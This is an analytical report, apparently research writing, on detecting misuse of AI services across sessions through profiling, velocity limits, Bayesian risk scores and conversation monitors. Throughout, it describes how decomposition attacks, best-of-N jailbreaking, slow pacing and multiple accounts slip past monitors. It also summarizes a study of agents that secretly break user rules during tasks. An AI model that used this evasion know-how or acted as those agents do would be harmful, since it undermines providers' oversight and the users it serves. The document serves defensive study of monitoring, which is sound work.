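Few studies have measured profiling on current AI systems or the networks around them, and the results vary widely. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, simulated a company with 200 employees, modelled on what Google has published about its infrastructure. One detector learned what was normal for each person, device and service, then flagged anything new or far from the average. It found 56 percent of the attacks but raised 317 false alarms a day. When Canale allowed only ten false alarms a day, the detector found 7 percent of the attacks.

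Those figures may be somewhat too pessimistic. The detector had less than a full day (12 hours) to learn what was normal, whereas Fawcett and Provost's had a month. But it raised 317 false alarms a day, and a longer record would have to reduce that number greatly before anyone could use the alerts without other evidence. Canale got much better results by combining the alerts with other signals.

Agents that do one fixed job should be easier to profile than people. *TraceAegis* (2025) learns the normal structure of an agent's work, such as the steps for sorting patients in a clinic, and checks whether new runs follow it. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) notes that *TraceAegis* reported an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) above 0.94. But *TraceAegis* needs labeled templates for each kind of job. A company can prepare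 these for its own clinic agent, but a provider can't prepare them for everything its customers do. The 2026 paper also cites a detector, trained on 35,000 synthetic records of agent activity, that wrongly flagged 66.7 percent of harmless data.

Employers already buy this kind of monitoring. Microsoft's insider-risk software, which looks for employees who leak data or break security rules, has a policy template that counts risky prompts to Microsoft's Copilot assistant as a warning sign. The software also has a separate risk score for AI agents, which Microsoft (2025) announced in December and scheduled for general release in June and July 2026.

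An employer has more context than an AI provider for judging a change in a user's behavior. Microsoft's alerts show the analyst an employee's role, employment status and earlier alerts. If someone moves from marketing to the security team and starts asking about malware, the employer knows why, while the AI provider sees only that the topic has changed.

### When someone steals an account

Profiling carries over best to stolen accounts. To go unnoticed, a thief would have to imitate the owner's recorded habits, which may not be visible from inside the account. Fawcett and Provost designed their system for this situation, in which one person's activity is added on top of another's. They note that it works only if the honest owner's behavior is fairly regular. An account that a developer uses for the same codebase every weekday is easy to protect this way, unlike a shared account used for many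 kinds of work.

When a provider suspects that an account was stolen, it can also ask the owner whether they made the requests and use the answers as labels. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes an arrangement of this kind for companies, in which signs of stolen credentials go directly to the customer's staff, but it gives no detection rates.

The main difficulty is that honest users also change their behavior. The best measurements come from advertising accounts, where a hijacker runs ads at the owner's expense. Palma, Kim and colleagues at Meta (2026) had a language model investigate 397 difficult cases that experts had also judged (*Business Compromise Detection with Agentic AI and LLM-driven Knowledge Discovery*). The model caught 92 percent of the hijacked accounts, but only a quarter of its flags were correct. In 109 of its 138 false alarms,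 the business had changed its ads' content, language or target country.

Palma and colleagues then had the model gather the evidence but left the final decision to a set of rules and probabilities learned from earlier cases. False alarms fell to 41, of which 32 involved such a change, but recall also fell, to 66 percent. The change may not have caused every error, because they sorted the errors only by whether a change was present. The cases were also deliberately hard, and trained reviewers agreed with the experts only 84 percent of the time. Even so, the pattern is probably similar for AI accounts, because their owners often change jobs, start projects and learn new things.

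A deviation from the profile can also mean that the account's owner has begun to misuse it. Insider-risk systems look for such deviations because an employee who decides to steal data also has a history of honest behavior. In these cases, asking the account holder is not a good way to check.

### When someone opens an account to attack

Palma and colleagues distinguish compromised accounts, which someone has taken from their owners, from abusive accounts, whose owners break the rules. Meta returns compromised accounts to their owners and warns them, and it penalizes abusive accounts. An AI provider that confuses the two will either punish the victim of a takeover or alert an attacker.

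A profile is of little use for detecting an account that was abusive from the start, because the abuse becomes the baseline. Suppose an attacker opens an account and runs about 50 network scans a day, with a standard deviation of 5 (illustrative numbers again). If the attacker runs 50 scans on day 40, the deviation score is zero. The steadier the attacker's activity, the less suspicious the account looks. An honest customer who usually runs two scans a day and then runs eight gets a much worse score.

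There may not be enough time to build a profile. Anthropic's systems flagged the 2025 espionage campaign within two weeks, so if its accounts were new when it began, a 30-day profiling period would not have ended by then.

Comparing a user with peers helps somewhat, because 50 scans a day is a lot for a typical new user. But it isn't a lot for a professional security tester, so an attacker whom the provider groups with testers would not stand out. Cisco Talos could not clearly classify the operator with 64 recovered sessions, even after reading them, and a provider would find it just as hard to choose a peer group for that operator.

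The provider can also look at the account itself. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) tested 24 features of social media accounts that are fixed at sign-up or build up slowly, such as posting rates relative to the account's age, the balance of followers and the form of the username. These features identified bots about as well as a model that also used the posts, even after the bots' posts had been rewritten to look more human. This method compares each account with other accounts, so it doesn't need a record of honest behavior from the account being checked.

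AI accounts provide less information for profiling, since they have no followers and often no public profile. The remaining signals are mostly the account's age, how its owner paid and how much the provider has verified. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* suggests making disposable identities more difficult to obtain, for example through stronger identity or payment checks. That would make it harder for an attacker to start again with a new account. But honest customers also start with new accounts, so a new account with few checks is at most a reason to examine its owner's requests more closely.

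## Velocity checks and slow attacks

A velocity check counts events of one kind within a time window and reacts when the count exceeds a limit. It needs no record of what is normal for the user, so unlike a behavioral profile, it works on an account's first day. Because it measures speed, an attacker who works slowly can stay under the limit.

### How a sliding-window counter works

A company that sets up a velocity check has four things to choose. The key is whatever the counter belongs to, such as a card, a device or an account. The event is what it counts, the window is how far back it looks, and the limit is the highest count the company will accept. One rule might allow five payments per card in any ten minutes (an illustrative figure, like the others in this example). When a new payment arrives, the system does the following:

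1. It looks up the times of the card's recent payments.
2. It deletes any that are more than ten minutes old.
3. It adds the new payment.
4. It counts the times on the list and compares the result with five.

Suppose a thief pays with a stolen card at 12:00, 12:02, 12:03, 12:05, 12:08 and 12:09. The last payment brings the count to six and triggers the rule. If the thief had waited until 12:11 to make the last payment, the system would have deleted the 12:00 payment first, and the count would have been five.

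A counter that resets at fixed times is simpler than a sliding window, but it can miss a burst that straddles the reset. A sliding window avoids this problem. To save memory on busy accounts, a company can store one total per minute instead of every timestamp, though this introduces a small error at the edge of the window.

A single time window is rarely enough. A limit of five payments in ten minutes still allows 720 a day. A limit of 30 a day would prevent that, but a thief could make all 30 payments in the first hour. Companies therefore use short windows to catch bursts and long ones to catch payments that add up slowly. They also apply the same rule to several keys, such as card and device, because a thief who tries hundreds of stolen cards once each never exceeds a limit per card but may exceed one per device.

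### Structuring

The closest thing in finance to a decomposition attack is structuring, or splitting up cash to stay below the American reporting threshold of $10,000 a day. The Treasury set that threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a review by GAO, Congress's auditors. In 2023 dollars it would be about $72,880.

Since 1987, banks have also had to add transactions together. According to FFIEC's *Currency Transaction Reporting*, part of the manual that federal bank examiners use, a bank totals the cash that comes in during one business day by or on behalf of the same person, across all its domestic branches, and separately totals the cash going out. If it knows that one person deposited $4,000 at each of three branches on the same day, it must report $12,000. Two companies with the same owner normally count as separate,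 but the bank can combine them if, for example, they share staff and an address.

Adding transactions together requires knowing who made them. One large bank told GAO that it records the identity of anyone who makes a cash transaction of $500 or more, in case later ones take the total past $10,000. It often collects information that never goes into a report.

Deposits spread over several days can stay below the daily reporting threshold, so the law treats structuring as a separate offense. FFIEC's *Appendix G* explains that structuring covers cash transactions in any amount, at one or more banks, on one or more days, if the purpose is to evade the report. Splitting deposits for that purpose is a crime even if the money is legal, and a counter can't measure purpose.

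Banks look for structuring with longer windows. FFIEC's *Suspicious Activity Reporting* describes one filter for cash transactions between $7,000 and $10,000, and another for smaller transactions, such as $3,000 each, that total about $30,000 over 15 days. It warns that filters flagging only daily cash above $10,000 may miss structuring. Slides by the consultancy CLA quote a 2006 federal penalty against Foster Bank, whose log of large cash transactions could not add up a customer's activity over several days.

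A match with one of these filters is only a reason to look further. Under the manual, banks should not assume structuring if a customer deposits $9,900 on Monday and another $9,900 on Wednesday. FinCEN (2025), the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, and the banking regulators jointly confirmed that amounts near the threshold do not alone require a suspicious activity report. The bank must know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer is trying to evade the rule.

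Financial institutions reported more than 900,000 structuring activities a year from 2019 to 2023, though nobody knows what share of structuring banks catch. Many law enforcement officials told GAO that the $10,000 rule is useful partly because criminals who try to avoid it behave in ways that are easier to notice.

But most of the cash reports appear to go unread. Institutions filed about 167 million in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, and law enforcement opened about 5.4 percent of them in that time through the government's main search portal. This figure leaves out searches that some agencies run on copies in their own systems. At the criminal investigation branch of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), almost 89 percent of investigations in fiscal 2025 had a cash report, suspicious activity report or similar filing on the main subject, but only 11.7 percent began with one. The records seem to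 help more with existing investigations than with starting new ones.

Acting on the pattern alone also went badly. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), an audit by the inspector general who oversees the IRS, found that the money came from a legal source in 91 percent of the 278 structuring investigations where the source could be determined. The owners ran businesses such as restaurants, jewelry stores and gas stations. In most cases, investigators seized the money based on the pattern of deposits, without first asking the owner about it. In 54 cases the owner gave a reasonable explanation, but investigators mostly did not follow these up.

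Some of these people may have broken the structuring law, but most did not appear to be running the criminal enterprises the program was meant to disrupt. In October 2014, the IRS decided to pursue only money from illegal sources, barring exceptional circumstances. It later invited about 1,800 owners to petition for the return of their money.

PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that the Treasury is considering higher thresholds that take into account how long a bank has known a customer. An AI provider could set its limits the same way, but honest new users would then face the strictest limits.

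### Limits an AI provider can set

AI providers limit how many requests an account can send per minute, mainly to share out computing capacity. These limits are a weak defense against misuse, because a busy coding agent may send more requests in an hour than an attacker needs for a whole task.

Counting refusals is more selective. A user who gets ten refusals in an hour may be searching for wording that works. But a careful decomposition attack produces few refusals. At the refusal rates most agents showed in the DecompBench tests, an attack with forty fragments would get about one refusal.

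A provider can also count near-duplicate prompts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords one prompt hundreds of times until a version gets past the model's refusals. To detect this, a provider can convert each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then count how many of the account's recent prompts are close to the new one. A company that uses a model to sort invoices also sends nearly the same prompt all day, so the counter should work better if it includes only prompts that the model refused or a filter flagged. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) shows that retries also help attackers against other kinds of monitor, so limiting retries has some value beyond stopping best-of-N jailbreaking.

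A provider has to keep prompts for a while to compare them. Since June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days of retention for its most capable models, including for business customers that otherwise have zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep prompts and replies after processing them. The company says it does this because some attacks, including espionage and data extortion campaigns, show up only across many requests. A near-duplicate check on those customers' requests can generally cover only the last 30 days. A count of requests could cover a longer period, because a provider can delete the text and keep the number.

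Persistence probably helped to expose the 2025 espionage campaign, though Anthropic has not said whether a counter raised the first flag.

### A fast attack and a slow one

The most direct velocity check against decomposition counts requests on a sensitive topic. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider allows each account ten security-related requests a day, and an attacker's task takes forty fragments. Suppose also that honest engineers each average three such requests per working day, or about 60 a month, with random variation that follows a Poisson distribution.

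| Limit per account | Forty fragments in one day | Two fragments a day for 20 days | Honest engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a day | Flag at the 11th | No flag | Flag on 0.03% of working days |
| 1 a day | Flag at the 2nd | Flag on the first day | Flag on 80% of working days |
| 39 in 30 days | Flag at the 40th | Flag at the 40th | Flag in more than 99% of months |

The limit of ten works well against the fast attack. The attacker gets only ten answers if the provider blocks further requests, and 10,000 honest engineers would cause about three false flags per working day. But the same limit never catches the slow attack. A limit of one a day catches it immediately but also flags four in five honest engineers every working day.

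A longer window doesn't help, because the attacker's forty requests are fewer than an average engineer sends in a month. The monthly limit also triggers only on the last request, when the attacker already has the other thirty-nine answers.

Real engineers are less regular than this. Someone fixing a security hole may send thirty requests in an afternoon and none for the rest of the week, so even the limit of ten would cause more false flags than the table shows.

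### Why fragments don't add up like money

Dollars are interchangeable, so five deposits of $9,000 add up to $45,000, and the reporting rule concerns that total. If someone spreads the deposits over several days, a daily sum misses the total, but a sum over a longer window recovers it exactly.

The number of fragments has no such fixed meaning. A user may ask forty security questions about unrelated bugs, while an attack may need only three. No DecompBench task has more than nine fragments, so an attacker could send all the fragments of any one task within an hour and still stay under ten a day.

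People who structure cash transactions to avoid a report often know the reporting threshold, so banks watch for amounts just below it. Staying just under an AI provider's request limit is much weaker evidence of intent, because developers routinely program their software to do that.

### Counting stages instead of requests

A provider could instead count how many distinct stages of a harmful task a user's requests cover. It might divide a network intrusion into finding targets, looking for weaknesses, breaking in, moving through the network and taking data. Five questions that covered all the stages would then count for more than forty questions about one stage. The attacker's speed would no longer matter, provided the window was long enough.

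This is closer to what makes a decomposition attack dangerous. It would not flag an engineer who only asks about fixing weaknesses, but it would flag a professional security tester, who may cover most of the stages in a single job. It also works only for kinds of attack whose stages the provider has worked out in advance.

Classification errors are a bigger problem than they first appear, because one wrong label is enough to fill a stage. Suppose a heavy user sends 1,000 harmless requests a month, and the classifier wrongly assigns 1 percent of them to one of the five stages at random (illustrative numbers again). Each stage then gets two mistaken requests on average. The chance that every stage gets at least one is

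(1 − e^(−2))^5 ≈ 0.48,

so nearly half of such users would appear to have carried out a whole intrusion. Requiring three requests per stage would reduce this to about 0.4 percent. But it would also mean that an attack needed at least fifteen fragments before the provider could notice it, which is more than any DecompBench task has. Counting only stages that involve the same target might work better, if the provider can recognize the target from one session to the next.

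No well-known study seems to have tested a simple stage count on an AI provider's traffic. DecompBench could supply the attacks for such a test, since its templates divide each task into steps, but measuring the false-positive rate would require real traffic.

### Which attacks a limit stops

If a limit allows L requests in a window of length W, an attacker who needs N requests and never exceeds the limit takes at least

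(⌈N / L⌉ − 1) × W,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Forty fragments at ten a day take at least three days, while six fragments can all go out at once.

A long enough delay is as good as a block against attacks that depend on many attempts. If a best-of-N attack needs 500 variations and the provider allows five refused near-duplicates a day, the attack takes at least 99 days. Speed limits also work against an agent that runs an intrusion largely by itself, because much of its advantage over a human attacker is its speed.

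The limit delays a patient attacker with a few dozen fragments to submit by only a few days. It also applies to each account separately, so an attacker with many accounts, like the developers who copied Anthropic's models, is delayed even less.

Slowing an attack helps only if the provider uses the extra time. Anthropic needed up to two weeks to flag the 2025 campaign and ten more days to map it, so stretching an attack from one day to three would not have given Anthropic enough time. A month might have been enough, but only if something other than the request count had led investigators to those accounts.

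## Scoring one user's requests together across sessions

A user-level risk score weights each request by how much more often attackers make such requests than honest users do, then adds up the weights over many sessions. A request limit counts every question on a sensitive topic equally, so it can't distinguish an engineer's forty questions from an attacker's. Adding up the weights can turn many very weak signals into a confident judgment, but only if the signals are reasonably independent and the attack is long enough to produce plenty of them.

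### Adding up weak evidence

Bayes' theorem gives the rule for combining evidence, which is simplest to write with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × ratio₁ × ratio₂ × ratio₃ × …

Each ratio is the probability that an attacker produces a signal, divided by the probability that an honest user does. Suppose a provider has one attacker for every 100,000 honest users, and an attacker is twice as likely as an honest user to ask a certain kind of question (illustrative numbers, as in the other invented examples below). One such question changes the odds from 1:100,000 to 2:100,000, which is no reason to act, but each further question of this kind doubles the odds again.

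| Signals | Odds that the user is an attacker | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 100,000 | 0.001% |
| 10 | 1,024 : 100,000 | 1% |
| 17 | 131,072 : 100,000 | 57% |
| 20 | 1,048,576 : 100,000 | 91% |

The twentieth question may look no worse than the first, so a filter that checks each message separately could let both through. The provider can store the logarithm of the odds as a single number for each user and add log 2 whenever a signal appears, without keeping the questions.

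Short attacks are a problem for this method. Even the longest DecompBench attack, with nine fragments, would raise the probability to only 0.5 percent. To reach even odds after nine fragments, an attacker would have to be 3.6 times as likely as an ordinary user to send each one. After six fragments, the ratio would have to be 6.8. A fragment about an everyday programming problem has a ratio close to 1, so even many such fragments would barely change the probability.

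An attacker may also have to send far more than twenty requests to produce twenty signals. If attackers show a signal in 20 percent of their requests and honest users in 10 percent, a request with the signal doubles the odds that the user is an attacker, but a request without it multiplies them by 0.8 / 0.9, or about 0.89. On average, an attacker would have to send about 260 requests before the odds became even.

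For the same reason, a long harmless record can hide a later attack. With these numbers, it takes nine signals to cancel the effect of fifty requests without one. A provider can prevent this by never letting the score fall below its starting value. Factories have long used this method, called CUSUM (cumulative sum), to notice when a machine drifts out of adjustment. But it makes honest heavy users more likely to cross the threshold by chance, because their harmless requests can no longer push the score below its starting value.

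### When the signals have a common cause

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signals are independent within each group. Among honest users, for instance, one suspicious question must not make a second one more likely. This assumption fails for professionals who work on a sensitive subject. A security tester asks about break-ins every day because it is their job, so the twentieth question adds little evidence beyond the first.

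Suppose 100 of the 100,000 honest users are security testers. Testers and attackers show the signal every time, and everyone else shows it half the time. The first signal still doubles the odds, but the later ones don't.

| | After 10 signals | After 20 signals |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers who showed them all | 1 | 1 |
| Testers who showed them all | 100 | 100 |
| Other honest users who showed them all | 98 | 0.1 |
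| Real probability of an attacker | 0.5% | 1% |
| Probability according to the multiplication | 1% | 91% |

Further signals don't help, because the other users have already been ruled out and the attacker behaves just like the 100 who remain. However long the record, a score based on this signal can't raise the probability that any one of them is the attacker above about 1 percent.

To get past that ceiling, the provider needs evidence that distinguishes attackers from testers. For example, a tester might name the same client for weeks, while an attacker might change their story about who owns the target from one session to the next. The provider could also count each subject once a month instead of once per request, which keeps repeated requests from inflating the total but discards some real evidence. Or it could have a language model read the requests together, because the model may detect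 that twenty questions belong to one job.

### A benchmark for monitors that remember users

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested that third option. (The paper first appeared under the title *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*.) They needed questions that a safe model would refuse, a weak model would get wrong and a capable model could answer. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, from a public benchmark called WMDP, into more dangerous versions. A question stayed in the set if it passed three filters:

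1. Several capable models that were willing to answer it agreed on the answer.
2. Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet refused it.
3. Two weaker open models got it wrong in at least four of five runs.

Filtering kept about 1 percent of the candidates, leaving 50 biology questions. A smaller set covers cybersecurity. Nobody checked the answers in a laboratory, so "correct" means that the capable models gave the same answer.

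In the main experiment, the attacker was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model that could send a stronger model up to twelve requests per question. When asked directly, GPT-5 got 1.3 percent of the biology questions right, because it refused nearly all of them. The best of four jailbreaks reached 18.7 percent. Decomposition reached 45.3 percent, and an improved version reached 50.6 percent.

The rise from 1.3 to 50.6 percent overstates how much GPT-5 helped. When Qwen2.5-7B split up the questions and answered the parts by itself, it scored about 30 percent, a little above the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options. GPT-5 therefore added roughly 20 points, and it added nothing for an attacker with Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model that scored 73 percent with or without help. That score is probably inflated, because Brown and colleagues had used a Qwen3 model to select the questions.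 Still, a provider's monitor can do little about an attacker who doesn't need the provider's model.

### How well it detected attackers

The benchmark measures detection with AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate for every threshold the monitor could use. AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. If two attackers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest users score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the attacker scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one attacker and one honest user, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

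AUC doesn't depend on the base rate, which makes it useful for comparing monitors, but it says nothing directly about precision.

Brown and colleagues first tested Llama Guard 3, an open message-level filter, on single prompts. The task was to separate fragments of the dangerous questions from fragments of the original WMDP questions, which frontier models almost never refuse. The filter's AUC was 0.60, rising to 0.76 after they trained it on a fifth of the data, with fragments from the same attack used in the test. Jailbreak prompts were easier to recognize, with an AUC of 0.71 before training and 0.89 after.

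They then simulated users with between 10 and 400 prompts each. Honest users had only harmless prompts, while attackers had a mix of harmful and harmless ones. In the simplest monitor, a classifier read a rolling window of each user's most recent prompts. The window had to be shorter than 100 prompts to fit into the classifier's context. This monitor worked well when about half of an attacker's prompts were harmful, but failed when harmless prompts pushed the harmful ones out of the window. That can happen without any effort by the attacker. Someone who sends 50 requests a day through a coding agent would fill a 100-prompt window in two days, so the monitor would miss an attack spread over a week.

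Their alternative keeps the most suspicious prompts instead of the latest ones. It works as follows:

1. The trained Llama Guard scores each new prompt.
2. A buffer for each user keeps the 30 prompts with the highest scores, however old they are.
3. With each new prompt, a second classifier reads the whole buffer, from most to least suspicious, and labels the user harmful or harmless.
4. If the label is harmful, the provider refuses the user's later requests.

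With Llama Guard as the second classifier, the AUC rose only from 0.76 for single prompts to 0.79 for users. With Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model, it rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The larger model was worse at judging single prompts but much better at judging thirty together, which suggests that combining the evidence takes more general reasoning ability than a small filter has.

An AUC of 0.86 is far too low to justify banning people. If the scores of attackers and honest users followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest users would catch about 21 percent of attackers. But the comparison was hard because the simulated honest users also asked about hazardous subjects, which made them more like the professionals in the earlier example than like typical customers. A current model might well do better than Llama 3.

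Precision fell as the share of harmless prompts grew. Harmless traffic affected the buffer much less than it affected scoring prompts one at a time, but enough of it still raised the false-positive rate considerably for every classifier tested. This may be partly because selecting the worst prompts makes heavy users look riskier. Suppose the first classifier mistakenly gives high scores to 5 percent of harmless prompts. An honest user with 20 prompts then has about one mistakenly high-scored prompt in the buffer, among 19 ordinary ones. An honest user with 400 prompts has about twenty, which fill two-thirds of the buffer. The second classifier could account for this if it also received the user's total number of prompts.

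A second weakness, which is harder to fix, is that a prompt enters the buffer only if it looks suspicious by itself. Well-made fragments, like most of those in DecompBench, don't look suspicious. If an attacker's fragments scored no higher than ordinary work, the buffer would fill with other prompts, and the second classifier would never receive the fragments.

### Monitors that follow one conversation

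Detection seems much easier when all the fragments are in one conversation. *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (ICLR 2026) presents a monitor that judges each new request together with all the earlier ones. The test set, DecomposedHarm, contains 4,634 tasks for agents, image generators and question-answering models, each with a version split into harmless-looking steps. Against GPT-4o, the split versions succeeded 87 percent of the time on average. As the monitor, a small model with carefully written instructions had a defense success rate of 93 percent. It outperformed the filter Llama Guard 4 and the reasoning model o3-mini, and cut costs by 90 percent and delay by half. The monitor also remained effective when unrelated tasks interrupted the harmful ones.

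The paper calls this kind of defense "surprisingly easy", but its result applies to steps in the same context. There, the conversation is short enough for the monitor to reread at every step, so it doesn't need a way to select what to keep. A provider could join a user's sessions end to end and run the same monitor on the result, but the amount of rereading would grow quickly. Rereading everything at each step means reading 55 requests in total for a conversation of ten, and 80,200 for a history of 400. Providers can avoid some of this rereading by storing intermediate results, but only for as long as they keep them.

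Timing also matters because recognizing an attack after the last useful reply doesn't prevent it, as happened with the network-flooding tool in the Talos logs. *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents TurnGate, a monitor that checks each reply before the user receives it. TurnGate estimates whether the reply, combined with the earlier conversation, would give the user enough to carry out the harm.

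To train TurnGate, Shen and colleagues created a dataset of attack conversations that branch into different continuations, and marked the earliest reply in each that would make the harm possible. They added harmless conversations that closely resemble the attacks, so that TurnGate would learn not to refuse people who are only exploring a subject. They report that it detected harmful intent substantially better than earlier monitors, with few wrongful refusals, and that it also worked on other subjects, attack methods and target models.

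"Enough" is harder to define across sessions. An attacker may already have part of the answer from another session, another provider or a textbook, so the reply that completes it may not look like the last piece. A provider could include the user's earlier sessions in the check, but not what the user learned elsewhere. To be safe, it would have to stop somewhat early, which would mean refusing more honest users.

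### Long histories confuse monitors

Models can now read very long texts, so a provider might simply give a model a user's whole history. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) found in *Paranoid Monitors* that this can work badly. They tested monitors on transcripts of an agent that reads a user's email, works out how much the user owes to friends and pays them. In the harmful versions, the agent also broke a rule, for example by paying the wrong person or splitting a forbidden transfer of $9,500 into three smaller ones. They lengthened the transcripts with ordinary email and file searches, the longest to more than 50,000 tokens (units of text, mostly words and parts of words).

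The monitor gave each transcript a suspicion score from 1 to 5. Yang and colleagues measured its success by the suspicion gap:

suspicion gap = average score of harmful transcripts − average score of harmless ones

Claude Sonnet 4.5 separated harmful from harmless transcripts reasonably well when they were short, but the gap between its scores for the two groups fell to almost zero above 50,000 tokens. In transcripts longer than 30,000 tokens, standard monitors sometimes scored the harmless versions higher than the harmful ones. The decline was sharpest when the evidence of a violation was scattered across the transcript, as in a decomposition attack.

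Dividing the work between two models improved the results. The first read the whole transcript and listed the relevant facts in neutral language, such as every payment with its amount and recipient. The second saw only this list, called a ledger, and gave the score. For most kinds of violation, the gap above 50,000 tokens rose to more than 1.5 points.

When the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 had to judge the split transfers directly, it refused in 80 to 100 percent of cases, depending on the length, apparently because it mistook the task for a request to help launder money. The ledger's neutral wording avoided these refusals, but it sometimes made the payments look so ordinary that the second model didn't recognize the pattern.

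The experiment studied agents that disobey their users within a single run, so it is only indirect evidence about users who spread an attack over weeks. Yang and colleagues also gave the first model separate instructions for each kind of violation, which told it which facts to collect. A provider looking for an unfamiliar attack wouldn't know which facts to put in the ledger. Counting the stages of an intrusion has a similar limitation.

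### Summaries of summaries

Anthropic developed a more general way to shorten histories for monitoring computer use, a feature launched in October 2024 that lets Claude operate a computer. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe the method in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. A model summarizes individual interactions and then summarizes those summaries, giving reviewers an overview of how someone uses the product. The paper presents the method as early research with room to improve.

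The second step can reveal harm that arises only from many interactions taken together. Opening a social media account is harmless, but a summary of 500 interactions that each opened one would look like preparation for a spam campaign. The summaries are also much shorter than the conversations, so a model or a person can review a month of use at once.

Summaries preserve repeated behavior well, but they may lose small details. Suppose a user asks in one session how a certain brand of door lock communicates with its server, and two weeks later asks for help with a program that sends messages to an unnamed server. A technical detail connects the two requests, but the first summary would probably leave it out because it didn't matter at the time. The final overview would mention an interest in door locks and some network programming. If the original conversations were kept, an investigator could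 go back and check them, but would first need a reason to look.

Before the provider can use a summary in a user-level risk score, a model or a reviewer also has to estimate how much more likely such a history is to come from an attacker.

### Self-assessment after every reply

Anthropic's newer system, which Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, produces output closer to a numerical score. After each reply, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the conversation so far. Claude states whether the user may have asked for something harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, and adds a sentence of explanation.

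The assessment takes little extra computation because the system has already processed the conversation to write the reply and still has the intermediate results in memory. A separate monitor would have to process the whole conversation from the beginning. According to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, self-assessment adds less than 2 percent to the computation needed to run the model, while some separate monitors use almost a quarter of the system's computing power.

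On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment caught 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1 percent. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so recall doesn't fall when both overlook the same fragments. Zhang and colleagues also report that the system has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed since June, which is some evidence that doesn't depend on the comparison.

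Larger models also detected more misuse at the same false-positive rate. In a comparison of four sizes that 凤凰网 describes, recall rose from about 16 percent for the smallest to 96 percent for the largest. When Anthropic left cyberattacks or financial fraud out of the training examples, recall for those categories hardly fell. This is encouraging for detecting new kinds of misuse, where hand-written rules and ledgers are weakest.

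The system assesses each conversation separately, then groups the flags by organization every night and sends accounts with several high-risk flags in a day to the safety team. In one investigation, it found more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse from a single business customer, and in September it led Anthropic to a group that was using Claude Code to automate investment scams. A monitor can recognize the kind of misuse in the child abuse case from one conversation. That case is evidence that grouping flags helps investigators find the worst accounts, but it provides little evidence about attacks in which no single conversation looks harmful.

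### Turning flags into a score

If the self-assessment figures are accurate, a flag is strong evidence, because the classifier is 0.78 / 0.01 = 78 times as likely to flag a harmful conversation as a harmless one. If the flags were independent, and all of an attacker's conversations were of the kind the classifier recognizes, three flags in three conversations would raise the probability that the user is an attacker from 1 in 100,000 to 83 percent.

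Both conditions usually fail. An honest security tester may get a flag for the same reason every day. An honest user with 300 conversations a month would get three flags by chance, so the score must also count the conversations without flags. And a fragment written to look like ordinary work is much less than 78 times as likely to get a flag, since attackers split their requests to avoid flags.

Weak evidence is most easily lost when scores are turned into flags. A flag is a yes-or-no decision, and at a false-positive rate of 1 percent, only the most suspicious conversations get one. Twenty conversations that are each slightly more suspicious than usual may produce no flags, so a count of flags would miss them. The provider could still add up their scores if it kept the score for every conversation, including those far below the threshold. Anthropic's assessments already include a priority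 score that may be usable for this, but a score meant for ranking reviews isn't necessarily a probability. The provider would have to check it against cases whose outcome it knows, and it has few of those.

### How the designs compare

The designs differ mainly in what they discard to keep a long history manageable.

| Design | What the provider keeps | When it decides | Extra cost | What it loses |
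|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running score | One number per user | At any time | Almost none after scoring each request | The requests behind the number |
| Rolling window | Fewer than 100 recent prompts | At each prompt | One model call | Everything older |
| Buffer | The 30 most suspicious prompts | At each prompt | One call, plus a score for every prompt | Prompts that looked harmless |
| Sequential monitor | The current conversation | At each request | A small model rereads the conversation | Earlier sessions |
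| TurnGate | The current conversation and the drafted reply | Before each reply | A check on every reply | Earlier sessions |
| Ledger | A list of facts | After reading the transcript | Two calls, one on the full text | Facts nobody asked for |
| Hierarchical summaries | Summaries at two levels | Afterward | A summary of each interaction and an overview | Details that seemed unimportant |
| Self-assessment | A label, a score and a sentence per conversation | In a nightly review | Under 2 percent more computing | Connections between conversations |

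Designs that decide at each request can stop an attack that takes only an hour, while a nightly review would usually find it after it had ended. But blocking a request immediately also shows the attacker which request caused the block. 凤凰网 reports that, for this reason, attackers' success rate fell only from 79 to 54 percent when Anthropic tried using self-assessment to block requests in real time. Anthropic therefore keeps self-assessment in the background and runs other classifiers on conversations as they happen.

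A provider could combine designs by keeping a running score for every user and having a stronger model read the summaries of the 1 percent with the highest scores. With 100,000 users, the model would read 1,000 summaries, and it could look for explanations and contradictions that a sum can't represent. However, it would miss any attacker whose running score fell outside the top 1 percent. If the running score put 60 percent of attackers in that group and the stronger model recognized 80 percent of those, the provider would catch 48 percent of all attackers.

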